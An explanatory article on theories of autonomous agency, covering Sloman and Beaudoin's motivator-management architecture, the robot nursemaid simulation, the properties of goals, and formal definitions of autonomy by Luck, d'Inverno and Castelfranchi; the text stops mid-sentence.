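# Autonomous agency as the management of one's own motivators under limited resources

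## The definition and where it comes from

In one tradition of cognitive science and artificial intelligence, a system is an autonomous agent if it can generate, prioritise, pursue, suspend and revise its own motivators with limited time, knowledge and processing capacity. A motivator is an internal state that carries a positive or negative evaluation of something and tends to influence attention, deliberation and action. Goals are the most familiar kind. The tradition goes back to Herbert Simon, the American economist and AI pioneer. The philosopher Aaron Sloman developed it from the 1970s on, and Luc Beaudoin, who wrote his doctorate at the University of Birmingham while Sloman taught there, has continued that work to the present. Engineers often use "autonomous" more loosely, for a machine that runs for long stretches without an operator, even if it never forms a goal of its own.

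Beaudoin (2026), in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, illustrates the idea with a household robot. While vacuuming, the robot detects that its owner has collapsed and forms a new goal of summoning medical help. Beaudoin counts this as a top-level goal because it does not serve the vacuuming. If the robot had instead stopped to empty a full dust bag, emptying it would have been a derived goal, one that an agent adopts as a means to another goal. If summoning help is treated as a means to the owner's survival, then the owner's survival is the top-level goal and the example still works. In a variant, the robot detects an intruder, and the goal of protecting the owner interrupts the cleaning.

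The other operations appear as the story continues. The robot ranks the owner above the carpet, stops vacuuming but keeps the task to resume later, and makes the call. If the owner sits up and explains that she only slipped, it revises its plan. It does all this without time for a full diagnosis, and it can be in only one place at a time.

Beaudoin's robot is imaginary, and he does not say how it came to care about collapsed owners. If a programmer wrote the rule "if the owner collapses, call for help", a sceptic would say that the goal belongs to the programmer, who merely stored it in advance. The example cannot settle this dispute, which is about what "own" means in the definition.

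The nearest published wording is the entry for "autonomous agent" in the glossary of Beaudoin's 2026 essay. It describes a system that can perceive, act and learn, is capable of "generating and regulating motivators (both top-level and derivative)", manages competing demands and keeps its behaviour coherent over time, and does so "under constraints of limited information, time, working memory, and computational resources". Elsewhere in the essay, Beaudoin comes closer to a list of operations when he singles out systems capable of "generating, managing, revising, suspending, and abandoning their own top-level motives". The essay is good evidence of his views but should not carry more weight than that, because it is a personal newsletter and he notes at the end that some of its text came out of exchanges with ChatGPT.

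In *Mental Perturbance*, Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020) gave an earlier definition that says more about the agent's surroundings. It describes autonomous agents as having several top-level motives, being able to generate and pursue their own, and living in a world that changes fast, that they can only partly predict or control, and that is "not necessarily friendly to their motives". These conditions matter because in an unchanging world, an agent with enough time could plan once and would rarely need to suspend anything. Beaudoin and colleagues also say that the definition is theoretical. They intend it as a starting point for other claims rather than a report of how people use the word "autonomous". One claim that should follow from it is that such an agent can deliberate about only a few things at once.

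### From Simon to Beaudoin

In a 1967 paper on the motivational and emotional controls of cognition, Simon asked how a mind with one main stream of processing can serve many goals. Sloman took up the question in a 1978 book and then in work with Monica Croucher. Their 1981 paper, *Why robots will have emotions*, traced emotions to interactions between motives, beliefs and percepts. An event may trigger a motivator generator, a mechanism that creates motivators when it detects certain conditions, and the resulting motivators may disturb processes that other motivators have started. Understanding emotions therefore requires understanding motives, which leads to the architecture of the whole mind. As Beaudoin and colleagues explain the argument behind the title, emotions would emerge in robots from mechanisms that designers had included for other reasons. In 1987 Sloman added the notion of insistence,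 a motivator's power to gain attention.

*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) lists what Simon and Sloman had postulated, and the list already contains most of the later definition. People have several motivators that do not derive from any single supreme goal. They cannot assess and plan for all of them at once. Other demands can interrupt whatever they are doing, yet constant interruption would leave them unable to function. They often stop at a solution that is good enough, which Simon called "satisficing", and they like actions that serve two purposes. They also have to notice facts that bear on goals they have already adopted. An agent who is trying to save a baby and learns that the baby has just died should drop the goal and work out which of her planned actions served only that goal. An agent's knowledge of the world is always incomplete, and some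 events happen too fast for anyone to think them through.

The paper belonged to the Cognition and Affect project, which started at Birmingham in 1991. In *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes*, Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright (1994) described the project as concerned with the design requirements for coping with many simultaneous goals, desires, preferences and intentions, which may be unrelated and at different stages of processing. Beaudoin and Sloman published again in 1993, and the project led to Beaudoin's thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents* (1994). Beaudoin later said the thesis examined what a system needs in order to generate, manage and pursue top-level and derived goals with limited time, information and computation. The 2020 and 2026 statements restate that programme and add more psychology.

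### Requirements first

Sloman and Beaudoin work from what they call the design stance. A researcher who adopts it first studies the environment where an agent must operate and lists what the agent must be able to do there. She then explores designs that might meet those requirements, builds one in simulation or hardware, checks the program against the design and the design against the requirements, and repeats the process. Beaudoin and colleagues derive a quick test for any theory of emotion from this approach, which is whether somebody could use the theory as the design for a working system. If not, they consider the theory incomplete or incorrect.

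A set of requirements can usually be met by more than one design. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, describes a "niche space" of possible sets of requirements and a "design space" of possible systems, with many routes between them. Rival designs for the same niche involve different trade-offs. He would therefore replace the question "What is a mind?" with the questions of how many kinds of mind there are and how their architectures differ. The definition of autonomous agency can reasonably be read the same way, as a specification that a system may meet in part.

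The method can show how one could build an agent that meets the requirements, but not that people work that way. Sloman acknowledges this limit, noting that an engineer will judge a design by its performance, while a psychologist will want a fairly close match with the processes inside the organism, and such a match may be very hard to detect. The requirements also come in large part from reflection on what everybody knows about human beings. He called all such work, including his own, "exploratory and speculative".

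### Three layers of control

This work produced an architecture with three layers: reactive processes, management processes and meta-management. Sloman argues for the management and meta-management layers by describing what goes wrong without each.

Reactive processes respond as soon as their triggering conditions hold, unless another reactive mechanism inhibits them. They run on dedicated circuits, so many responses can occur in parallel. Sloman suggests that insects may have only reactive processes. A purely reactive system cannot represent and compare several possible actions before choosing one, and it breaks down in situations for which it has no ready response.

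Management processes assemble new combinations of actions and evaluate them in a temporary memory before the agent commits to one. (Sloman calls this layer "deliberative" in his talk; "management" is the term in Beaudoin's work.) Trying the combinations out in the world would be slow and often dangerous, because there are so many of them. An agent that has to make *K* choices from *N* types of component faces about *N*<sup>*K*</sup> possibilities, so ten choices among ten types already give ten billion. The drawback of this flexibility is that a single general facility serves many tasks and can be busy when a new one arises. Practice helps somewhat. A learner driver has to think about every gear change, but with training the reactive layer takes over and leaves management free for other tasks, such as holding a conversation.

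Meta-management monitors and controls management. An agent may keep working at a problem it cannot solve, or pursue one goal in a way that undermines another, and the management layer may not detect the pattern. Meta-management keeps some record of how deliberation has gone, evaluates it against the agent's long-term objectives and changes how the agent deliberates. Sloman thinks three layers may be enough, without an endless series of further supervisors, because the third can also monitor itself. He doubts that this monitoring is complete, though. Meta-management may receive incomplete and misleading reports, "not unlike senior management in a large organisation".

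Beaudoin and colleagues use a version of this design called H-CogAff. It belongs to a wider family of architectures and is the one Sloman and others intended for human-like agents. Its reactive layer creates motivators without waiting for the other two layers, and an attention filter keeps the less insistent ones from interrupting management. In the vacuuming robot, a reactive mechanism would detect the collapse and create the goal. Management would work out whom to call and what to do about the half-cleaned room. Meta-management would intervene if the robot had spent a minute comparing hospitals. The layers do not operate in a fixed sequence, and some functions span more than one. Perception, for example, feeds reactive responses directly and also helps management compare plans, as when a chess player looks at the board.

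Sloman conjectures that many animals have management without meta-management. If he is right, such an animal could generate, weigh and pursue goals, but it could hardly question a goal it had already adopted, since Beaudoin assigns that ability to the reflective layer. It would meet most of the definition but fall short on the requirement to revise its goals.

### The robot nursemaid

To try these ideas out, Beaudoin and Sloman specified a small artificial world, which Sloman had first sketched in 1986. An intelligent but immobile machine, the nursemaid, looks after robot babies in a nursery. Its job is to secure the well-being of as many of them as possible; other things being equal, it prefers the older, faster and healthier ones. New babies keep arriving, with some advance notice from an administrator. Fences and opaque walls divide the nursery into areas, with gates between them, and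 the babies move about and get into trouble:

- Ditches surround the nursery, and a fall can be fatal.
- Batteries run down, and the only recharge point is in one particular area.
- Overcrowding gives babies a tendency to hit one another. A baby that has become a thug loses the tendency only in isolation.
- Injured and sick babies recover in the infirmary, but only while a nanny is present, and recovery slows once there are more than three patients.
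- A dead baby makes illness more likely in its section, and eventually elsewhere, until the nursemaid has it removed.

The nursemaid sees and acts only through the nannies, simple robots inside the nursery. A nanny can see through fences but not through walls, cannot talk to other nannies, and moves to another section only on the nursemaid's orders. Most can carry one baby at a time, but a strong one can carry two. Nannies also run on batteries, which drain faster when they carry a load, and it takes two ordinary nannies or one strong one to carry a stranded nanny to the recharge point. When a nanny detects a problem, it sends a signal that may give the nursemaid a new goal, even when the nursemaid is already working on another. Beaudoin and Sloman treat the nannies as part of the nursemaid's perceptual and motor systems because they wanted to model one mind, not a team. They deliberately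 limited that mind's capacity, so it cannot respond to every signal.

Suppose the nursemaid is working out how to reduce crowding in one area, where a baby has begun to hit the others. A nanny reports that another baby is close to a ditch. Almost immediately, a second nanny reports that a baby's battery is nearly flat, and the only nanny near enough to help is the one in the infirmary, where three patients will stop recovering if she leaves. None of these problems is hard on its own, but the nursemaid has to decide which to think about, for how long, and what to put aside meanwhile.

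The nursemaid domain is an incomplete model of autonomy. Beaudoin and Sloman wanted it to require several independent sources of motivation, and they deny that human behaviour comes from one top-level goal. Yet the designers gave the nursemaid an overall role, and nearly everything it does can be read as a means to the babies' well-being. Its goals are independent mainly in how they arise. For example, a signal from a nanny can give it a goal without any reasoning from the overall aim.

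The programs developed more slowly than the theory. In 1991 Beaudoin was still implementing the nursemaid, using a design later called NML1. Sloman and Poli built SIM_AGENT, a software toolkit for exploring architectures of this type, which at that stage ran in simulated rather than real time. In 1996 Sloman conceded that "the implementations inevitably lag far behind the speculation" and that he had not spelled out a complete working architecture. A year later Wright and Sloman (1997), in *MINDER1*, presented an agent for a simulated, changing world that they called a "partial realisation" of the architecture. As predicted, the interaction of its parts produced perturbance, a state in which insistent motivators disrupt management and meta-management cannot easily stop them. In 2020 Beaudoin and colleagues wrote that the theory still needed more concepts, more precise ones, and software that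 implements them.

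## What a motivator is

When a nanny reports a baby near a ditch, the nursemaid acquires a goal, and that goal is a motivator. The term also covers more than goals, and its meaning has shifted since the 1980s. Beaudoin and Sloman quote Sloman's wording from 1987, which defines a motivator as any mechanism or representation that tends to "produce or modify or select between actions in the light of beliefs". Under this definition, the routine that creates a goal when a ditch signal arrives would be a motivator, as would the goal itself and the rule that ranks a healthy baby above a sick one.

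Beaudoin and colleagues defined a motivator more narrowly in 2020, as a brief or long-lasting dispositional control state at some level of a control hierarchy. It includes a positive or negative evaluation of something, at least tends to distract executive functions (their name for management and meta-management together), and produces or triggers explicit motives, which tend to influence behaviour. "Dispositional" means that the state can be present without showing. For example, a mother's concern for her child persists while she reads a newspaper, and would show if she heard a scream.

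Under the 2020 definition, a motivator generator is no longer a motivator, because it is a mechanism and not a state. The clause about distraction also narrows the class. A system without a management layer has nothing for a motivator to distract, so if insects have only reactive processes, as Sloman suggests, they have no motivators under this definition. They might still have motivators in the 1987 sense, if we credit them with beliefs.

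Under the 2020 definition, every goal must produce further goals, because Beaudoin and colleagues use "goal" and "motive" interchangeably and also count goals as motivators. This is plausible for the goal of keeping a baby alive, which produces the goal of moving it, but less so for the goal of opening a gate, which a nanny simply carries out. They admit that their recursive concepts make communication difficult, but point out that software handles recursive representations easily.

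*Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* avoids this problem with looser wording. There, a motivator is a "value-bearing control state", something the agent treats as relevant or insistent, consciously or not. Motivators can produce other motivators but need not, and a value that shapes someone's career for decades qualifies even if it never interrupts her. All three definitions require a motivator to influence action, and the two later ones also require evaluation, as does the working definition given at the start. Requiring evaluation excludes plain beliefs, such as the belief that the ditch is deep, while requiring influence excludes evaluations that don't affect what the agent notices, considers or does.

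### Desires, preferences, rewards and intentions

Desires are motivators, and so are standards. A person may keep a tedious promise because of a standard she holds, without any desire to keep it. This distinction is easy to lose in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, a widely used design for software agents, which represents the agent's objectives as desires and intentions.

A preference compares at least two things, but a single signal can give an agent the goal of rescuing a baby without the agent considering any alternative. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015) nevertheless derives desires, goals and intentions from the agent's preference orderings among outcomes, treating all three as facets of one notion, the acceptable outcome. Beaudoin and Sloman instead describe an agent that acquires goals from many sources and then has to compare them, often with only partial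 success.

A motivator is active before the agent acts, whereas reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that follows an action and changes what the agent tends to do later. An intention is a goal or plan the agent has committed to, so the nursemaid may have a dozen goals but only two intentions.

The word "goal" varies most in usage. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) defines it as "something desired" and deliberately includes norms, standards, rewards, missions and the background motivations that lead to particular goals. This definition covers nearly all motivators. For Beaudoin, a goal is one of three kinds of motivator and specifies a state of affairs to bring about, keep, hasten, delay or prevent.

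### Goals, standards and attitudes

Beaudoin takes the three kinds, with some changes, from *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, a 1988 book by the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins. Each kind has its own scale of evaluation. Goals concern what is desirable. Standards, which are norms, ideals or constraints, concern what deserves praise or blame. Attitudes, which are likes, dislikes, tastes and interests, concern what is appealing.

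Suppose a dinner guest loves the taste of veal, believes that eating it is wrong, and wants to avoid offending her host. Her attitude and her goal give her separate reasons to eat the veal, and her standard gives her a reason not to. If she eats it, she may enjoy the meal, feel guilty and be relieved that the host is happy. A theory with only goals could treat the standard as a goal of never eating veal, but it would then have trouble explaining her guilt. People who fail to reach a goal are disappointed, but they do not usually blame themselves unless they also think they fell short of a standard.

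Motivators of one kind also produce and change motivators of other kinds. Someone who thinks she ought to apologise may form the goal of apologising, and a student who took up mathematics for the sake of a career may come to love it. An attitude can exist without any goal, as when someone likes a melody but has no wish to hear it now.

### The parts of a goal

Beaudoin's 1994 thesis treats a goal as a structure with several fields, like a record in a database. The table shows the main fields for the ditch emergency. Baby 7 and the values are invented, but they fit the rules of the nursery.

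| Field | What it holds | The nursemaid's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A possible state of affairs | Baby 7 is in the ditch |
| Attitude | What the agent is disposed to do about that state | Prevent it |
| Beliefs | Whether the state holds now, and how likely it is | Not yet true, but likely soon |
| Importance | How much achieving the goal matters to the agent | High, because a fall can be fatal |
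| Urgency | How costs and benefits depend on timing | About a minute, then too late |
| Insistence | The goal's power to gain attention | High, from a quick rule about ditches |
| Intensity | The goal's tendency to drive overt action | Low at first, high once a rescue is under way |
| Commitment status | Whether the agent has adopted, postponed or rejected the goal | Undecided, then adopted |
| Plan | The actions meant to achieve the goal | Send the infirmary nanny to fetch Baby 7 |

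Here, "attitude" means a stance towards the goal's content, not a like or dislike in the earlier sense. It needs its own field because the same content can belong to several goals. For example, the nursemaid wants to make "Baby 7 is in the infirmary" true when the baby is hurt, keep it true while the baby recovers, and make it false afterwards to free the place. Work on BDI agents draws part of this distinction. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) covers both achievement goals and maintenance goals. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which discards its destination as a goal on arrival, and a thermostat, which has to keep the temperature within a range. Beaudoin's scheme adds attitudes towards timing, such as wanting something to happen sooner.

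Importance can be derivative or non-derivative. The nursemaid is designed to treat the well-being of babies as important in itself. Sending the infirmary nanny matters only as a means, so its importance depends on the alternatives as well as on the end. If a second nanny stood beside the ditch, sending the first would matter very little, although the baby's life would matter just as much.

Beaudoin and Sloman call urgency *terminal* when it measures the time left before the agent can no longer achieve the goal. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. If Baby 7 is six metres from the ditch and moving towards it at a tenth of a metre per second, the nursemaid has a minute to save it. Urgency is *gradual* when delay makes the result worse, as when a student loses five points for each day that a paper is late. Urgency can also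 fall with time, as when a gardener misses the planting season and must wait for the next one. A related quantity is the chance that something goes wrong in the meantime. The longer a bicycle is left unlocked, the more likely it is to be stolen.

Insistence is a quick estimate of importance and urgency, and it can be wrong. A rule that makes every report of a baby near a ditch highly insistent will do so even when the baby is walking away. The mechanism need not store insistence as a number. Beaudoin and colleagues note that it may be implicit in how the agent responds to certain situations. A parent may have learned to perceive some situations as dangerous to her child, so that they draw her attention without any calculation. The record is therefore partly an idealisation, and some of its entries describe how the system tends to behave.

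An agent doesn't have to fill in every field at once. The ditch goal may capture the nursemaid's attention before the nursemaid has carefully assessed its importance, and it may become an intention before a plan exists. Beaudoin and Sloman also have the agent assess the goal's cost, which here includes three patients who stop recovering when their nanny leaves.

### Why one "strength" is not enough

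A simpler design would give each motivator one number and let the highest win. The warehouse robot in *What is an intelligent system?* works roughly this way when the drive to recharge its battery outweighs the delivery of a package. A design from *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) computes an "urge" for each need by the formula

*u* = *ω* × *φ*(*t* − *n*)

where *ω* is the base importance of the need, *t* is its target, *n* is its present level, and *φ* is an urgency function that can rise sharply as the gap grows. If *ω* is 0.8 and *φ* comes to 0.5, the urge is 0.4. If *ω* is 0.5 and *φ* comes to 0.8, it is again 0.4. An important need that is moderately unmet and a lesser need that is badly unmet get the same score, though they may call for different responses. The architecture does not discard the difference entirely, because later processes receive the state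 of the needs as well as the urges. "Urgency" also means something else here. It depends on the size of the shortfall, whereas in Beaudoin's sense a large shortfall is not urgent if the agent can make it up equally well next month.

Beaudoin's main argument against a single strength comes from cases where a motivator is high in one property and low in another. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have a recurring thought of harming someone she loves. The thought is highly insistent, but its intensity is very low, since it horrifies her and she has little or no disposition to act on it. Suppose the thought keeps pushing a recipe out of her mind while she cooks, but she goes on cooking and harms nobody. If one number determined both what she thinks about and what she does, the thought's number would have to be higher than the recipe's to explain the interruptions and lower to explain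 her actions. Adding that something inhibits a strong impulse doesn't save the single number, because the inhibition is a second quantity.

The motivator in this case is insistent but not intense if it is described as an impulse to harm. If it is described as a dread of causing harm, it may also be intense, because people with such thoughts often hide knives or avoid being alone with the person they fear harming.

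Beaudoin uses motor tics in Tourette syndrome to illustrate low executive controllability. Executive controllability is the extent to which management and meta-management can regulate a motivator or its effects, and many tics have high intensity but little of it. However, a tic may not involve a motivator at all, since it may not express any evaluation. The same doubt applies to Beaudoin's example of pulling a hand from a hot stove. Both examples show that a tendency to act can escape deliberate control, but they are weaker evidence about motivators in particular.

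Someone may judge that she needs to lose weight, and that doing so is important or even urgent, yet the goal seldom comes to mind and does little to change what she eats. It is important but neither insistent nor intense. Commonsense psychology seems to need a notion of importance separate from influence on behaviour. An economist who infers people's preferences from their choices might say that the goal cannot matter much to her, but would then have no way to describe her complaint that she is neglecting something that matters. *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (Hobbs and Gordon, 2010) axiomatises importance alongside trying, success and failure.

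At the other extreme is the earworm, a tune that keeps running through one's head. Beaudoin and colleagues use it to argue that a motivator could have no importance, urgency or intensity and still be insistent. It is unclear whether a tune that the listener neither likes nor dislikes evaluates anything, as their definition requires. Beaudoin offers the clinical cases as illustrations and cites no clinical studies for them, but one clear example is enough to show that two properties are distinct.

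Even importance alone may not be a number. Beaudoin and Sloman describe a committee member who will not tolerate unjustified discrimination and opposes any proposal in which he recognises it. Recognising the discrimination is enough to trigger his response, so assigning his norm an enormous or infinite weight would be unnecessary. They add that a goal that serves someone's health and one that serves her friendships may have no common scale, which matters when an agent has to rank them.

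### Is "motivator" only a label?

All of this assumes that motivators are real states that cause behaviour. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the psychologists Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach challenge that assumption for much of the psychology of motivation. Their main example is the "need for competence", a basic need to master the environment. Psychologists use it to explain why monkeys work at puzzles, and why people explore without any obvious reward and spend years learning difficult subjects. Murayama and Jach object that this need is a black box, because the explanation leaves open what it is and how it generates the behaviour. Explaining motivated behaviour by an inner generator of motivated behaviour also risks an infinite regress.

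They worry that a successful prediction makes people stop asking about the mechanism. This differs from the familiar complaint that such explanations are circular, because they grant that a need for competence can predict behaviour that nobody had observed when the concept was introduced. Because psychologists identify the need by the behaviour it is supposed to cause, they also cannot say exactly where it ends and self-esteem or self-efficacy begins. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of the need for competence on mathematics exams. She should control for self-esteem if it is a separate influence on results, but if it is part of the need, controlling for it removes some of the effect she is trying to measure.

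Murayama and Jach would start from the computations that produce behaviour. In the models they use as an example, an agent detects a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding the missing information would be, and looks for it if the estimate is high enough. Finding it is rewarding, so the agent comes to value that kind of information more. The new knowledge also reveals further gaps, so the search continues. An observer would say that this agent wants to master its world, yet no component of it represents a need for competence. On their view, "motivation" is a label that people apply to regularities in behaviour and experience that these underlying processes cause.

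The architectural account shares their aim, since Beaudoin and colleagues also want theories that somebody could use to build a working system. It also uses "motivator" to refer to something that a label for regularities could not capture. In one of their examples, a hungry agent under attack detects a source of energy and forms a motive to approach it. The attention filter blocks the motive, so it never reaches management and the agent does not approach. The motive appears in neither behaviour nor deliberation, but it exists, and lowering the filter's threshold would let it through. An engineer could check this in a robot by inspecting the memory, but the claim is much harder to test in a person.

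The account often renames broad human motives without explaining them. Beaudoin discusses "effectance", a motivation towards competence that he takes from the psychologist Robert White, whose work is also the source of the need for competence that Murayama and Jach criticise. He prefers to treat effectance architecturally, as a propensity to generate top-level motivators whose pursuit tends to increase competence. This describes what the propensity produces but not what triggers it or how it works, which is the same fault Murayama and Jach find in the need for competence. Their own example could supply the missing explanation, in which a motivator generator might detect a gap in knowledge, estimate the value of closing it and create a goal of finding out.

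That combination would still leave a disagreement, because the models Murayama and Jach describe may not need an explicit goal. They cite a 1996 model by Shultz and Lepper that reproduced experimental findings on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent attitudes, without including a motive to be consistent. If many human motives work this way, Beaudoin's records with their separate fields would describe a possible kind of mind, but not the human mind.

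Murayama and Jach do not think a theory can dispense with motivation altogether. They concede that their own example contains something like a motivation to seek rewarding information, and that such constructs become narrower as the analysis goes deeper. They also treat the black-box problem as a matter of degree, worst for constructs meant to explain a wide range of behaviour. By that standard, the problem is fairly minor for the goal of keeping Baby 7 out of the ditch, because the goal is specific and Beaudoin and Sloman describe the signals that can give rise to it. To explain in the same way why a woman takes up the violin at fifty, a theorist would have to say what condition the woman's motivator generator detected and how the resulting goal became insistent enough for her to consider it.

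## Reactive, goal-assigned and autonomous agents

Responding to conditions, pursuing an assigned goal without supervision, and having goals of one's own are different abilities that are easily confused. A thermostat, a chess engine, a worm and a soldier under orders show that some of these abilities can exist without the others.

In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2011) contrasts systems that merely react to a stimulus with systems that represent a goal and act when the world fails to match it. A lamp with a motion sensor merely reacts. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target that somebody set and keeps the room at that target, so in a minimal sense it pursues an assigned goal. Neither device can acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

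A chess engine needs no help during a game and may play far better than its owner. But Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) point out in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* that it has a "one-track mind". It cannot decide to do anything other than play chess.

An agent with no assigned goal does not necessarily have goals of its own. Covrigaru and Lindsay note that a worm might be searching for food, or might just move about until it comes across some and then react by reflex.

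The soldier pursues an assigned goal, but she also wants to survive and see her family again, and she can weigh the order against those goals. Castelfranchi distinguishes orders, which an agent needs some motive to follow and could disobey, from goals written into a system, which leave it no real choice. The soldier and the chess engine differ in this way, even though both were assigned goals by someone else and the soldier is more closely supervised. In the terms that Castelfranchi (1995) introduced in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, the engine has executive autonomy, which concerns how to carry out a goal, while the soldier has motivational autonomy, which concerns what goals to have.

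### A formal hierarchy

The computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, built similar distinctions into a hierarchy of definitions. They wrote it in Z, a language for specifying programs exactly. An attribute is a perceivable feature of the world, and an action is an event that changes the environment. From these they define three kinds of entity:

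| Entity | Definition in words | Added condition |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Something with attributes and actions it is capable of | None |
| Agent | An object with at least one goal | goals ≠ { } |
| Autonomous agent | An agent with at least one motivation | motivations ≠ { } |

Every autonomous agent is an agent, and every agent is an object. In their companion paper, *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995), Luck and d'Inverno call an object without goals a neutral object, and an agent without motivations a server agent.

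Luck and d'Inverno define a goal as a state of affairs to be achieved, and an entity can be assigned one merely by serving somebody's purpose. A cup that holds a person's coffee is that person's agent. When it stands unused on a table it is only an object, but it becomes an agent again if somebody turns it upside down on a pile of papers to use as a paperweight. Luck and d'Inverno do not claim that the cup possesses the goal, so their usage is wider than Beaudoin's, in which a goal is an internal state of a kind the cup lacks.

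A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate or adopt goals. Greed, for example, does not specify any state of the world, but it may give someone the goal of robbing a bank. In Beaudoin's terms, greed would be a motivator but not a goal.

Luck and d'Inverno need motivations to stop a regress. The cup gets its goal from the coffee drinker, but if every agent got its goals from another agent, no goal could ever start, so some agents must generate their own. This argument shows only that goals need a source, and Luck and d'Inverno do not require that source to be free of anyone else's design. They describe a factory robot with three motivations, which are achievement (fixing tyres to cars), hunger (keeping up its power) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its power runs low, the robot replaces the goal of fitting tyres with that of recharging. They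 count it as autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its situation, even though its designers presumably chose all three motivations.

On these definitions the thermostat and the chess engine are server agents, and the soldier is an autonomous agent. The worm remains a problem, because the notation requires an autonomous agent to have at least one motivation but gives no test for what counts as one. The factory robot raises the same difficulty. Fitting tyres to cars is a describable state of affairs, so by Luck and d'Inverno's criterion "achievement" looks more like a standing goal than a motivation. If a standing goal counts as a motivation, someone could say that the thermostat has a motivation of comfort, which generates a goal of heating whenever the room gets cold.

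### Absolute, adjustable or relative

Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as absolute: "It either exists or it does not." This follows from their definition, since a set either has members or is empty. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, compares this view with "adjustable autonomy", which engineers use to decide how far to trust a software agent. In one such scheme, by Barber and Martin, an agent's autonomy is its share in making a decision. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that decides jointly has less as the number of partners grows, and one that only takes commands has none. An engineer can then give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable.

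Luck and colleagues object that dependence and autonomy are different things. A researcher who cannot finish a paper without a co-author still formed the goal of writing it. An autonomous agent may even form the goal of submitting to someone else's authority, as a volunteer does when she joins the army. A week later she may have almost no say in where she sleeps or when she eats. Her adjustable autonomy has fallen sharply, but in the absolute sense she is as autonomous as before. Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from someone, for a given goal, in a given context. The volunteer now depends on the army for her meals but not for her opinions. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) add that belonging to an organisation can increase an agent's autonomy by giving it powers and resources.

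The absolute view is useful as a threshold because it stops people from concluding that a machine has its own goals just because nobody is watching it. It is less convincing as a claim that autonomy does not come in degrees. Luck and colleagues set aside, in a parenthesis, the possibility that goal generation itself comes in degrees, but a robot that can generate three goals plainly has less of this ability than a person who can generate thousands.

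### Adopting someone else's goal

Anyone can give an unused cup a goal by pouring coffee into it, but according to Luck and d'Inverno, an autonomous agent will help another only when helping is to its "motivational advantage". Castelfranchi's 1995 paper includes a similar condition, self-interested goal adoption, among the properties that give an agent control over its goals. Under this condition, the agent adopts another's goal only when doing so serves a goal it already has.

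Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, gives a definition of adoption itself:

Goal-adopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal(*x*, *p*, Bel(*x*, Goal(*y*, *p*)))

An agent *x* adopts another agent *y*'s goal *p* when *x* has the goal *p* because it believes that *y* has it, and keeps it only while that belief lasts. An agent may do this for something in return, as when a baker adopts a customer's goal of having bread in order to be paid. Two people carrying a piano adopt each other's goals because they want the same result, so either would lose by cheating. Castelfranchi also recognises altruistic adoption, in which the helper expects no personal advantage, but he thinks it is rare.

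Castelfranchi insists that being autonomous does not mean being selfish, so the word "self-interested" in the 1995 condition does not rule out altruism. The motive behind an adoption can be concern for others. Suppose a woman gives a kidney to a stranger and wants nothing in return. She already wanted sick people to get well, and adopting the stranger's goal serves that wish. She can therefore have agreed autonomously without a hidden selfish motive.

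This reading lets the altruist count as autonomous, but it weakens the condition, because for any act of help one can invent an earlier goal that the act served. The condition excludes anything only if there is separate evidence for the earlier goal, for instance that the woman had been giving blood for years. Even then it does not exclude a perfectly obedient servant whose only goal is to do what his master wants, since every command he follows serves that goal. Covrigaru and Lindsay's requirement of several independent top-level goals would exclude him, because he has no other goal to weigh a command against.

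The soldier is closer to the servant than to the altruist. Castelfranchi says a general wants soldiers to obey an order because it comes from the right person, not out of friendship, fear or even agreement with the plan. A soldier can refuse to act, but refusing does not cancel her duty. Obeying serves a goal she already has if she respects the general's authority, but it also does if she is only afraid of prison, so that condition does not separate willing service from coercion.

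### Is autonomy in the eye of the beholder?

Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that autonomy is a property of a description, not a fact about the system described, and so depends on the observer. They note that people consider dogs autonomous but not chess computers, although both are, as far as science can tell, deterministic. Unpredictability cannot explain the difference, so they ask what makes people see a system as autonomous.

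Their answer is that autonomy depends on the ability to choose among several top-level goals, which need not be new. In a deterministic system, they argue, every new goal either comes from outside or is a subgoal of an existing one. Someone choosing between television and the cinema makes an autonomous decision even if both goals were there already. A multi-user operating system acquires a new goal whenever somebody starts a program, yet few people would call it autonomous. Some of an agent's top-level goals should be maintenance goals, which they call "homeostatic", such as always having clean dishes in the cupboard.

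Covrigaru and Lindsay are closer to Luck and d'Inverno than they first appear. In Luck and d'Inverno's formal model, an agent "generates" goals by retrieving them from a store of known goals and picking the set that best serves its motivations, which Covrigaru and Lindsay would call goal selection.

The article lists ten features that strengthen the impression of autonomy, including selective attention, survival in varied conditions, fluid movement and freedom from further programming. No single feature is essential, and some affect only the impression. A chess robot that rotates its hand gracefully to swap two pieces may look more alive than one that jerks, but the two have the same goals. Having several top-level goals is different, because an engineer could check for them in the program. The article explains well why people attribute autonomy, but those attributions could still be right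 or wrong.

A more recent argument concerns agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, which autonomous agents share with many simpler systems. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, claim that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior choices by whoever measures it. They take four conditions of agency, largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each requires such a choice:

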